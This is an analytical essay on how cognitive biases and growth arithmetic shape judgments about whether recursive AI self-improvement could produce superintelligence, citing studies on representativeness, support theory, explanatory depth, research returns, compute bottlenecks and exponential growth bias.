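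Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example relies on a good fit rather than a cause. Linda is a fictitious 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake. The students had judged probability by how well each statement matched their picture of Linda, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic.

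A listener can accept the idea of AI that helps build better AI without imagining anything new, because nearly everyone is familiar with using tools to make better tools. Machinists use lathes to cut the parts of more accurate lathes, and engineers use computers to design faster computers. Coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already modify their own software.

This familiarity is partly good evidence. If tools have improved tools many times, AI improving AI should not be surprising. But the same examples offer little support for the claim that this leads to an intelligence explosion. Better lathes never led to runaway improvement in lathes. That isn't strong evidence against an explosion either, because people designed the lathes, and Good's argument depends on machines taking over the design. A listener who finds the whole argument familiar has probably carried that feeling over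 from its first step.

### Imagining it for a while

A causal story also makes people picture the outcome, and picturing it may be enough to make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Both groups had the same campaign news, and Carroll chose which victory each would imagine, so evidence about the election can't explain the difference.

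In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their forecasts were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it comes to mind more easily, whether or not anyone has worked out its causes.

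Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different account. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. This assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, so they give the alternatives less consideration. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it.

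Following Good's argument is such a task. The reader supposes that an ultraintelligent machine exists and works out what it could design, without considering how research might stall before anyone built one. If Koehler is right, the reader could finish more confident that the machine will exist, although the argument assumes this and offers no support for it.

Simplicity probably helps too. Tešić and Hahn list it among the features that make an explanation easier to believe, and few explanations of a large historical change are as simple as Good's.

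Imagining an event repeatedly can add to the effect. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, participants imagined some future events often and others seldom, then rated how plausible they were. The ratings averaged 2.93 for the events imagined often and 2.60 for the rest. People who have thought about recursive self-improvement for years have imagined it many times, and some of their confidence may come from that. They have usually also read more of the evidence than other people, so their confidence alone doesn't show how much comes from repetition and how much from evidence.

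These effects could lead people to find the mechanism more credible than the end state. It is easy to picture a program that writes code, tests it, keeps the better version and repeats the process, but hard to picture an intelligence as far beyond a person as a person is beyond a mouse. If being easy to imagine adds credibility, it adds more to the mechanism than to the end state, regardless of the evidence for either. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a theoretical paper, describes a similar difference in how people think about the climate. It argues that people can think through a sequence of causes, but need more imagination to consider unprecedented and highly nonlinear futures.

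### Listing the ways it could happen

Koehler and Tversky later developed a general theory of how descriptions change estimates, which they published as *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different numbers. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ as opposed to an alternative $A$ is

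$$P(H,A)=\frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(A)}$$

where $s$ is the support for a description, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to the person's mind. The theory also assumes that support can grow, and never shrinks, when someone "unpacks" a hypothesis into separate possibilities that together cover the same ground:

$$s(H)\;\le\;s(H_1\text{ or }H_2\text{ or}\ldots\text{or }H_n)$$

Listing possibilities separately may remind people of cases that the general description did not, or make those cases more prominent. In one experiment, people gave a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide", though every homicide is one or the other.

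Suppose that superintelligence has a support of 2 in someone's mind and its absence a support of 8, so the person gives superintelligence a 20% chance. An advocate then lists ways it might arrive, such as a self-improvement loop, people training ever larger systems, or the enhancement of human brains. If its support rises to 4, the judged chance becomes 4 out of 12, or 33%. A sceptic could instead list ways it might fail to arrive, such as diminishing returns, a shortage of chips, a war or a ban. If that raised the other side's support from 8 to 14, the chance would fall to 2 out of 16, or 12.5%. The judged chance changes in both cases even though neither list contains new information. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion describe success in far more detail than failure, and by this theory that alone should make an explosion seem more likely.

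Unpacking a claim into alternatives is easy to confuse with telling a story in steps. Any one of the possibilities on the advocate's list would be enough, while the steps in Good's argument must all happen. Adding an alternative can make superintelligence more probable if nobody had counted it before, but adding a required step cannot. Listeners may respond to both in the same way, because each adds detail and brings reasons to mind.

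The evidence for support theory is mixed. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students in Britain and the United States questions such as how likely it is that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. The average answer to such questions was 56.2. Naming a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") gave practically the same average, 57.3, but naming an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets") lowered it to 44.6. Under support theory, naming an example should never lower the estimate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that people judge a general description by its typical cases, so naming a typical example adds nothing and naming an atypical one lowers the estimate.

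Their result makes it less certain that adding detail helps an advocate. For someone who already associates superintelligence with self-improving machines, describing the self-improvement loop might change nothing, much as naming oil prices changed little for the forecasters in Istanbul. A list of mechanisms that started with surgically enhanced brains might even make superintelligence seem less likely. The clearest gains in these experiments came from details that people found convincing but hadn't thought of themselves.

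### Knowing what a mechanism does without knowing how it works

People also tend to think they understand a mechanism better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of those things work, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

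People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain than afterwards. The difference was moderate in two of the studies, at about half a standard deviation. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts, and in people's understanding of what a policy would do.

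One likely reason is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people can mean either when they ask "How does this work?" Someone who asks this while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work.

"AI designs better AI" describes what a self-improvement loop does. Explaining how the loop works means saying how the system would choose which change to try, where it would get the computing power to test it, and how it would tell a real improvement from a lucky benchmark result. Most importantly, it means saying why the improved system would be better at *AI research*. AlphaZero improved at Go but never became better at AI research. Many people who find the loop obvious have probably never asked what would make the next version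 a better designer, and unless it is one, the gains don't feed back.

Discovering this gap should make people less sure that they understand the loop, but it is only weak evidence that the loop would fail. A mechanism can work even when people overrate their understanding of it, as they do with zippers. The illusion may also affect doubters. Someone who says that diminishing returns will stop the process could find it just as hard to explain which returns would diminish and how quickly.

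Someone who tries to explain recursive self-improvement might become less sure about AI without having found a flaw in the idea. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants, in which people tried to explain one thing and then rated their understanding of several. After trying to explain how a zipper works, participants also said they knew less about how snow forms. Trying to explain a zipper can't reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge of snow, so the attempt seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

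The modesty that comes from failing to explain something can still be useful. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had failed to explain how an economic issue works, or how a helicopter flies, moved their opinions on economic issues further towards the view of professional economists than towards that of the general public. Deferring to experts gives less guidance on superintelligence, because the experts disagree.

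Experts have the illusion too, though perhaps about different topics from other people. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works. AI researchers could therefore be overconfident about the loop because it is part of their field. People who ask a chatbot about it may have a similar problem. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI makes people feel they know whatever they could look up, and that people can mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

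### Multiplying the steps

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Scenarios bias people towards outcomes that need a series of likely steps and away from outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. An intelligence explosion is easy to describe as a series of likely steps, but it could fail in many different ways. If ten independent obstacles each had a 7% chance of stopping the process, there would be a 52% chance that at least one of them would stop it.

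The standard defence against a persuasive chain is to give each step a number and multiply. For the five claims in Good's argument, at 80% each, this is the sum that gave about 33%:

$$P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times\cdots\times P(5\mid 1,2,3,4)=0.8^5\approx 0.33$$

If a forecast depends on five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that every step so far has happened falls from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%. Most people don't do this calculation in their heads. According to Tversky and Kahneman, earlier studies showed that people generally estimate the probability of a combination of events to be higher than the product of the individual probabilities. A listener who finds every step quite likely may therefore feel that the conclusion is quite likely too.

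The result depends heavily on the numbers. If each of five steps is 90% likely, the conclusion is 59% likely; at 70% each, it is 17% likely. Few people could say whether they think a feedback loop is 80% or 90% likely, yet over five steps that difference decides whether the conclusion is more likely true than false. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd may also choose low numbers for that reason, and then the result only reflects their original opinion.

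A more serious objection is that the formula needs the probability of each step *given that the earlier ones have happened*, but people who go down a list often judge each step by itself. The two probabilities can differ greatly when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is the kind of work that machines can do well. If it is, each of the five steps has a 98% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 26% chance. Judged by itself, each step has an 80% chance, and multiplying these gives 33%. But the chance that all five happen is 68%, about twice as high.

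This is because each step that happens is evidence that the next will too. In the example, the second step has a 92% chance once the first has happened, the third has 96%, and the last two have 98%. Something similar could well be true of AI. If AI systems had already improved one another through many generations, a person who once gave the final step 80% should probably give it more. However strongly the steps are correlated, though, five steps that each have an 80% chance can't have more than an 80% chance of all happening, and if some of them made others less likely, that chance could be as low as zero.

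The number of steps also matters. A sceptic can split five steps into ten, and if people still give each one 80%, the product drops to 11% even though nothing about AI has changed. Splitting an 80% step into two equally likely parts should give each part about 89%, but nobody makes that adjustment automatically. The steps therefore tend to make the conclusion seem too likely when they are told as a story, but can make it seem too unlikely when someone splits them finely and multiplies the probabilities.

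Finally, the product leaves out later dates and other routes to superintelligence, and including them can change the conclusion. Dropping the condition that superintelligence comes soon raises the 33% to 41%. If people would also have a 20% chance of reaching it by another route when the loop fails, the total becomes 53%. A person could therefore keep the 80% for every step and still think superintelligence slightly more likely than not.

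## Whether a self-improvement loop leads far beyond human intelligence

The third of the five steps in Good's argument, that the process continues for long enough, is probably the hardest to put a number on. It depends on how large each improvement is relative to the one before, and a small difference in that ratio can completely change the outcome.

### One loop, three endings

Suppose the first generation of self-improving AI gains one unit of ability, and each later generation gains $r$ times as much as the one before it. After $n$ generations the total gain is

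$$1+r+r^2+\cdots+r^{n-1}=\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}\qquad(r\neq 1)$$

and if $r$ is exactly 1, the total is simply $n$.

| $r$ | Total after 3 generations | Total after 30 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 9.6 | never passes 10 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 164 | no limit |

The top row resembles Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, but each gain is only 10% smaller than the last, so the shrinking is much harder to recognise early on. An observer who saw only the first three generations could hardly tell the rows apart, because the highest total is only 22% above the lowest and nobody can measure AI ability that precisely. After thirty generations, the highest total is seventeen times the lowest.

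The ratio probably won't stay the same either. Suppose it starts at 1.1 and later drops to 0.9. The total levels off at about 19 if the drop comes after five generations, and at about 112 if it comes after twenty. Even a perfect measurement of $r$ today wouldn't show which to expect.

A total with a limit can still be very large, depending on the units. If each unit is a tenth of the human level, a limit of 10 means that AI gains one human level and stops. If each unit is a doubling of ability, the same limit means an ability about 1,000 times the starting level. The most demanding advocates Thorstad cites require an increase of that size for superintelligence.

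Walsh's point about scales therefore applies here too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating for chess players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. So someone who says that AI's gains are shrinking should specify the scale.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

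Economists who study AI research ask a similar question in another form: when research effort doubles, how many times does the quality of AI software double? They call the answer the returns to research effort. (They often write it as $r$ too, but it isn't the ratio in the table.)

Suppose AI systems did all the research. If the software became twice as efficient, a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they would improve the software further. If the returns are exactly 1, the larger workforce just makes up for good ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. The doublings speed up if returns are above 1 and slow down if they are below 1.

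Chan and colleagues use this equation:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the software, and the left side is its growth rate. $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help, $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $c$ is a constant. The returns to research effort are $\lambda/\beta$.

Returns estimated from historical data on three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging over the subfields gives $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues find that progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

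The same arithmetic shows that the equation can't hold for long. If every doubling took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, so the software would become infinitely good roughly two months after the pace had risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues say that such models break down at extreme values, and that the returns must eventually fall below 1 because progress will reach computational and physical limits. The equation may describe part of an intelligence explosion quite well, but it doesn't show how long that part would last.

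The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. Computing power also grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the apparent gains from better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimated returns too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make the returns look too low.

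Suppose the returns are below 1, say $\lambda=0.8$ and $\beta=1$. Each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. If the first again took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take a little over six years, rather than the roughly 17 months Chan and colleagues calculated, but would still make the software 512 times better.

This is very different from the first row of the table, where the total could never pass 10. Ord explains that diminishing returns in the standard equations slow growth but can never stop it. He adds that this is only a by-product of the equations' simplicity, and that more flexible ones can easily produce a ceiling. So a doubter who says "diminishing returns" could mean that progress will slow down, which is an objection only to the dates, or that it will stop, which is an objection to the end-state claim.

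However, software can improve without becoming more intelligent. If "512 times better" means that AI runs 512 times as efficiently, a company gets 512 times as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says researchers have yet to model an actual intelligence explosion. He thinks the labour model may be a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But if a million competent researchers can't do what one genius can, even a huge number of AI workers might not produce superintelligence.

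### Chips and waiting

The calculations so far assume that extra AI researchers always have something useful to do. But AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models on chips, and a loop that improves only software doesn't make any chips. Ten times as many researchers might choose better experiments, but they would have to share the same chips.

How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from how AI companies responded when the price of computing changed relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means that researchers can largely replace computing power, so software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion if the returns to research are high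 enough. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are.

The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one model, which counts computing power directly, the elasticity is 2.58, well above 1. In the other, which counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, it is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

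The two models disagree because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest AI models grew so quickly that experiments at their scale became more expensive. So the answer depends on whether AI researchers need large experiments. Chan and colleagues say this is unclear, since researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and might learn to do so more reliably.

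The data can't settle the matter either. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every year, each company used one third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two figures may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over the decade.

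Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. This loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because it requires building chips and data centres. A shortage of chips could therefore rule out an intelligence explosion within two years but still allow superintelligence within twenty.

Even with unlimited chips, each turn of the loop would take time. A large training run can last three months or more. Ord calls the time for one turn the generation time, and he argues that recent models of self-improvement wrongly leave it out. Their equations have every improvement feed back instantly, but real improvements arrive in steps.

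He compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too near a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length, whereas with AI each step could last months.

In the most extreme scenario, ability becomes infinite by some date. This can't happen if improvement comes in discrete generations of fixed length, because only a finite number of generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount, however fast the gains grow. For ability to become infinite, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit before the date.

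If each generation takes less time than the one before, ability can grow without limit in a finite time even if the gains don't increase. Suppose every generation gains one unit, as in the middle row of the table, and the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time is then $1+0.9+0.81+\cdots=10$ years, the same sum that kept ability below 10 in the first row. Within those ten years, infinitely many generations would gain infinitely many units.

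Ord doesn't expect this to happen. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but designing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Speeding up only the fastest of these would soon stop helping.

Ord finds it more plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over the research, then settle into fast exponential growth once the time between AI generations could shrink no further, and finally level off near some ceiling. (Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling is a separate question.) Such a course rules out infinite ability but not superintelligence. He points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

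### Whether fast growth would last

Thorstad doubts that AI's intelligence would grow quickly for long enough to far exceed ours. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves and not from the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

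His second reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can make nine tenths of a process almost instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only about ten times faster. Third, he cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence responds to computing power in the same way, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to keep growing exponentially.

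The best reply to the first point uses Thorstad's own example. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Ideas became much harder to find over that period, but progress continued because companies put far more people and money into research. A self-improvement loop would also add researchers, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas would stop it only if the workforce grew too slowly to compensate. The estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 already take that difficulty into account.

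The bottleneck argument implies a limit on how fast research can go, but not on how much it can eventually achieve. Research that was permanently ten times faster would bring a century of progress in ten years. The speed limit can also rise. If the share of the work that AI can't do shrinks from a tenth to a hundredth, research can become a hundred times faster. However, Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

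On the third point, the chess and Go results are linear partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invites critics of his measures to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and there is now at least one candidate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human professional. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

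Ord warns that an infinite result on that measure would only mean that an AI never failed at the kind of computer work that METR tests. The AI might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. So METR's measure meets Thorstad's request for exponential growth in performance, but not his request for an account of intelligence that would justify expecting superhuman powers.

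Thorstad makes a stronger case against Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observed that Alan Turing's capacity for design differed relatively little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single point on a curve, from a time when most of the easy ideas in computing were still unused. It can't show that gains would stay proportionate through many rounds of self-improvement. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

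The same objection applies to the newer estimates of returns. They cover far more than a single point but still only a short stretch of history, while the end-state claim is about what happens after AI has improved by many orders of magnitude. Ord similarly concludes from a mathematical argument that no measurement over a finite stretch can show whether growth will explode without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

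His result is just as much a problem for confident doubters. Measuring returns below 1 today would be evidence against an explosion but wouldn't rule one out, because returns might rise later. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but none shows that it would slow before AI had far surpassed people. For that claim, he relies mostly on his view that growth lasting that long is extraordinary and so deserves a low prior.

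### What the measurements show so far

AI already contributes to its own improvement. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built by Google DeepMind, found better algorithms that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues, the company's AI did 1% of its research and development in March 2026 while people supervised only in broad terms, and by August that share had grown to 26%. Anthropic describes this as work that its model Claude "leads".

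Anthropic reported these numbers about itself and used its own models to rate the work. More importantly, Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times faster. This is consistent with Anthropic also reporting no sustained doubling of its pace. The calculation leaves out the help that Claude gives people with the other 74%, but it shows how AI's share of research can rise quickly without much acceleration.

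Agents are also better at some parts of research than at others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and an automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshop standards can be somewhat lower than those of the main programme. But if agents can run experiments well and can't yet turn them into research that experts accept, people still limit the pace of research.

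Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the whole loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, without more people or more chips. Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They write the condition as a product of three quantities:

$$\text{returns to research}\times\text{effect of ability on research}\times\text{effect of software on ability}>1$$

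They estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of the software raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that rise must roughly double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research productivity by only about 50%.

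So the loop has about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain itself. At that strength, it still amplifies progress from other sources. In a simple version of the model, steady growth in people and chips produces $1/(1-0.6)=2.5$ times as much progress as it would without the loop. At 90% of the required strength, the multiple would be ten. Research could therefore speed up greatly before it became self-sustaining, and observers might find it hard to tell when that had happened.

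Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the 9% and 15% are rough figures. They get returns of about 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would raise the returns to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the present 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

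They think the effect per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But they warn that an acceleration could begin and then stop, which they call a growth spurt. For example, if training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, progress might be very fast for a while. But even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before.

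The acceleration could also be narrow. Computers can quickly check whether a change to an algorithm makes it faster, so AI can learn a lot by trying many changes. But research in biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI might therefore become extraordinarily good at improving AI, and at mathematics and programming, without improving nearly as much elsewhere. In that case, even a sharp acceleration wouldn't produce superintelligence.

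### How people misjudge compounding

Even someone who knew how strong the loop was would have to work out where it leads, and people tend to underestimate how large a compounding quantity becomes. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. None of the experiments on it described here concerned AI.

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to have been the first psychological experiment on how people predict exponential growth. They showed people figures that grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year and asked them to predict the value for 1979, the tenth year. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but 90 percent of the participants predicted less than half of that.

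According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people in experiments extrapolate exponential growth as if they were applying a constant growth factor that is much too small. By the paper's formula, they would project a quantity that multiplies by about 2.7 every year as if it grew by roughly 22% a year. After five years, they would expect it to be less than three times as large, when it would actually be about 148 times as large. Showing people more of the series doesn't help, as the paper's title indicates. Someone who has watched AI improve for many years may therefore be no better at projecting its progress than someone who has watched it for less time.

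People misjudge some trends less than others. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends on scatterplots and found that people extended straight lines accurately and with little bias. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the same kind of change was shown as a falling quantity instead of a rising one. For AI, that might mean describing how the time needed for a year's worth of progress shrinks instead of how fast ability grows.

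The bias also affects how people save and borrow. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Someone who deposits $1,000 a year at 7% interest for that long pays in $40,000 but ends up with about $200,000. (This is the sum from the table with $r=1.07$ and forty generations.) Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) that American households more prone to the bias borrowed more and saved less.

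Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found the same error in three studies in the United States in late March 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading quickly. People tended to think that the number of cases was growing in a straight line, and helping them avoid this mistake increased their support for social distancing. The number of cases had not changed, so their earlier view had come partly from misjudging its growth.

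If people make the same mistake about AI, we might expect it to make them too sceptical, but only if the improvements really do compound. Someone who extends the table's first three generations in a straight line will predict about 33 for the bottom row, where the right answer is 164, and about 27 for the top row, where the right answer is 9.6. The habit that makes people underestimate compounding growth also makes them overestimate growth that is slowing down, so exponential growth bias can't explain every wrong forecast about AI, or even every sceptical one.

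A low forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. In an experiment, the correct answer is the one that continues the formula, but Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most real growth of this kind happens under some limit, so a curve that flattens may be a better model for the long run. An epidemic, for example, slows down as the virus runs out of people to infect. Someone who expects a limit to slow AI progress in a similar way may give the same low forecast as someone who can't do the calculation.

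To tell whether a doubter underestimates exponential growth or expects the gains to shrink, we could ask how much more or less each generation of AI would gain than the one before, and what the gains would add up to after thirty generations, counting the first gain as 1. Someone who answers "10% more" and "about 35" has exponential growth bias, and should become less doubtful after seeing that the total is 164. Someone who answers "10% less" and "about 10" has done the arithmetic correctly, and changing that person's mind would take evidence that the gains won't shrink.

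## Why an extreme end state is hard to picture and easy to dismiss

Someone can correctly calculate that thirty generations of growing gains add up to 164 units of ability and still have no idea what an AI at that level would be like, because nobody has defined the unit. Most people know only one measure of intelligence, IQ, and it stops being meaningful just above the level of the smartest people alive.

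### Where the IQ scale ends

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If scores followed a bell curve all the way up, one person in 44 would score above 130 and one in eight billion above 195. There are about eight billion people, so the ranking ends at around 195. An IQ of 1,000 would belong to one person in $10^{784}$, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. That score would indicate how rare someone was in an impossibly large population, but it wouldn't describe what that person could do.

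An AI that outscored everyone would come first in this ranking, but the ranking couldn't show by how much, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show the winner's lead. A high IQ score is also weaker evidence about an AI than about a person. People who do well on such tests tend to do well at other mental work, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI's excellent result on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities. By the same reasoning, an AI's silly mistakes don't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence.

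The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Why computers won’t make themselves smarter*, uses IQ "for the sake of convenience" to describe self-improvement. He imagines a person with an IQ of 300 working out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, and doubts that intelligence works this way. A reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects that the example sounds implausible because the step is so large. If a step from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, fifty steps of that size would reach 350.

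But dividing an increase into small steps doesn't make the whole increase possible. An athlete can't jump over a house by raising the bar one centimetre at a time. No one can say how large Chiang's step from an IQ of 300 to 350 is, either. On the bell curve, those scores correspond to one person in about $10^{40}$ and one in about $10^{62}$, but these figures measure rarity, not ability.

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski makes fun of such numbers in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016) by imagining a joke-telling robot that spends a weekend improving itself. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived, and everyone who talks to it dies laughing. The story is ridiculous partly because nobody knows what "ten thousand times funnier" would mean, and "ten thousand times more intelligent" has the same problem. That is a good reason to reject the number,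 but not to conclude that machines can't far exceed people at proving theorems or designing chips, where anyone can compare the results.

### How much room there is above people

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks everyday experience gives people the wrong scale for intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he says people picture a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal socially only with other people. His own scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point near the left-hand end, and continues far to the right. He places the two men close together because their brains have the same parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while the design of a chimpanzee's brain is much further from both. When he showed this diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, Hofstadter said that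 Einstein should be way off on the right.

Both could be correct. Yudkowsky measures distance in brain design, but superintelligence is a matter of ability, and a small change in design can make a large difference to ability. That would make minds far beyond Einstein's easier to believe in, but it wouldn't show that they are possible. Yudkowsky admits that he filled the right-hand part of his scale from science fiction, and that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. He has better evidence that human brains are far from the best possible. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which a cheap calculator does instantly.

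Cegłowski thinks the arguments for superintelligence are "somewhat silly", but he agrees that nothing in physics caps intelligence at the human level. Before people built motorcycles, he says, a cheetah might have looked like the fastest thing possible. Evolution had no direct path to a motorcycle, and it may have had none to much smarter minds. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people, and nobody knows how to find out.

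Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are finite, and asks why the limit of intelligence couldn't be at the human level or just above it. It could be, but a finite limit can also be far above that level. The speed of light, for example, is a finite limit about ten million times a cheetah's top speed.

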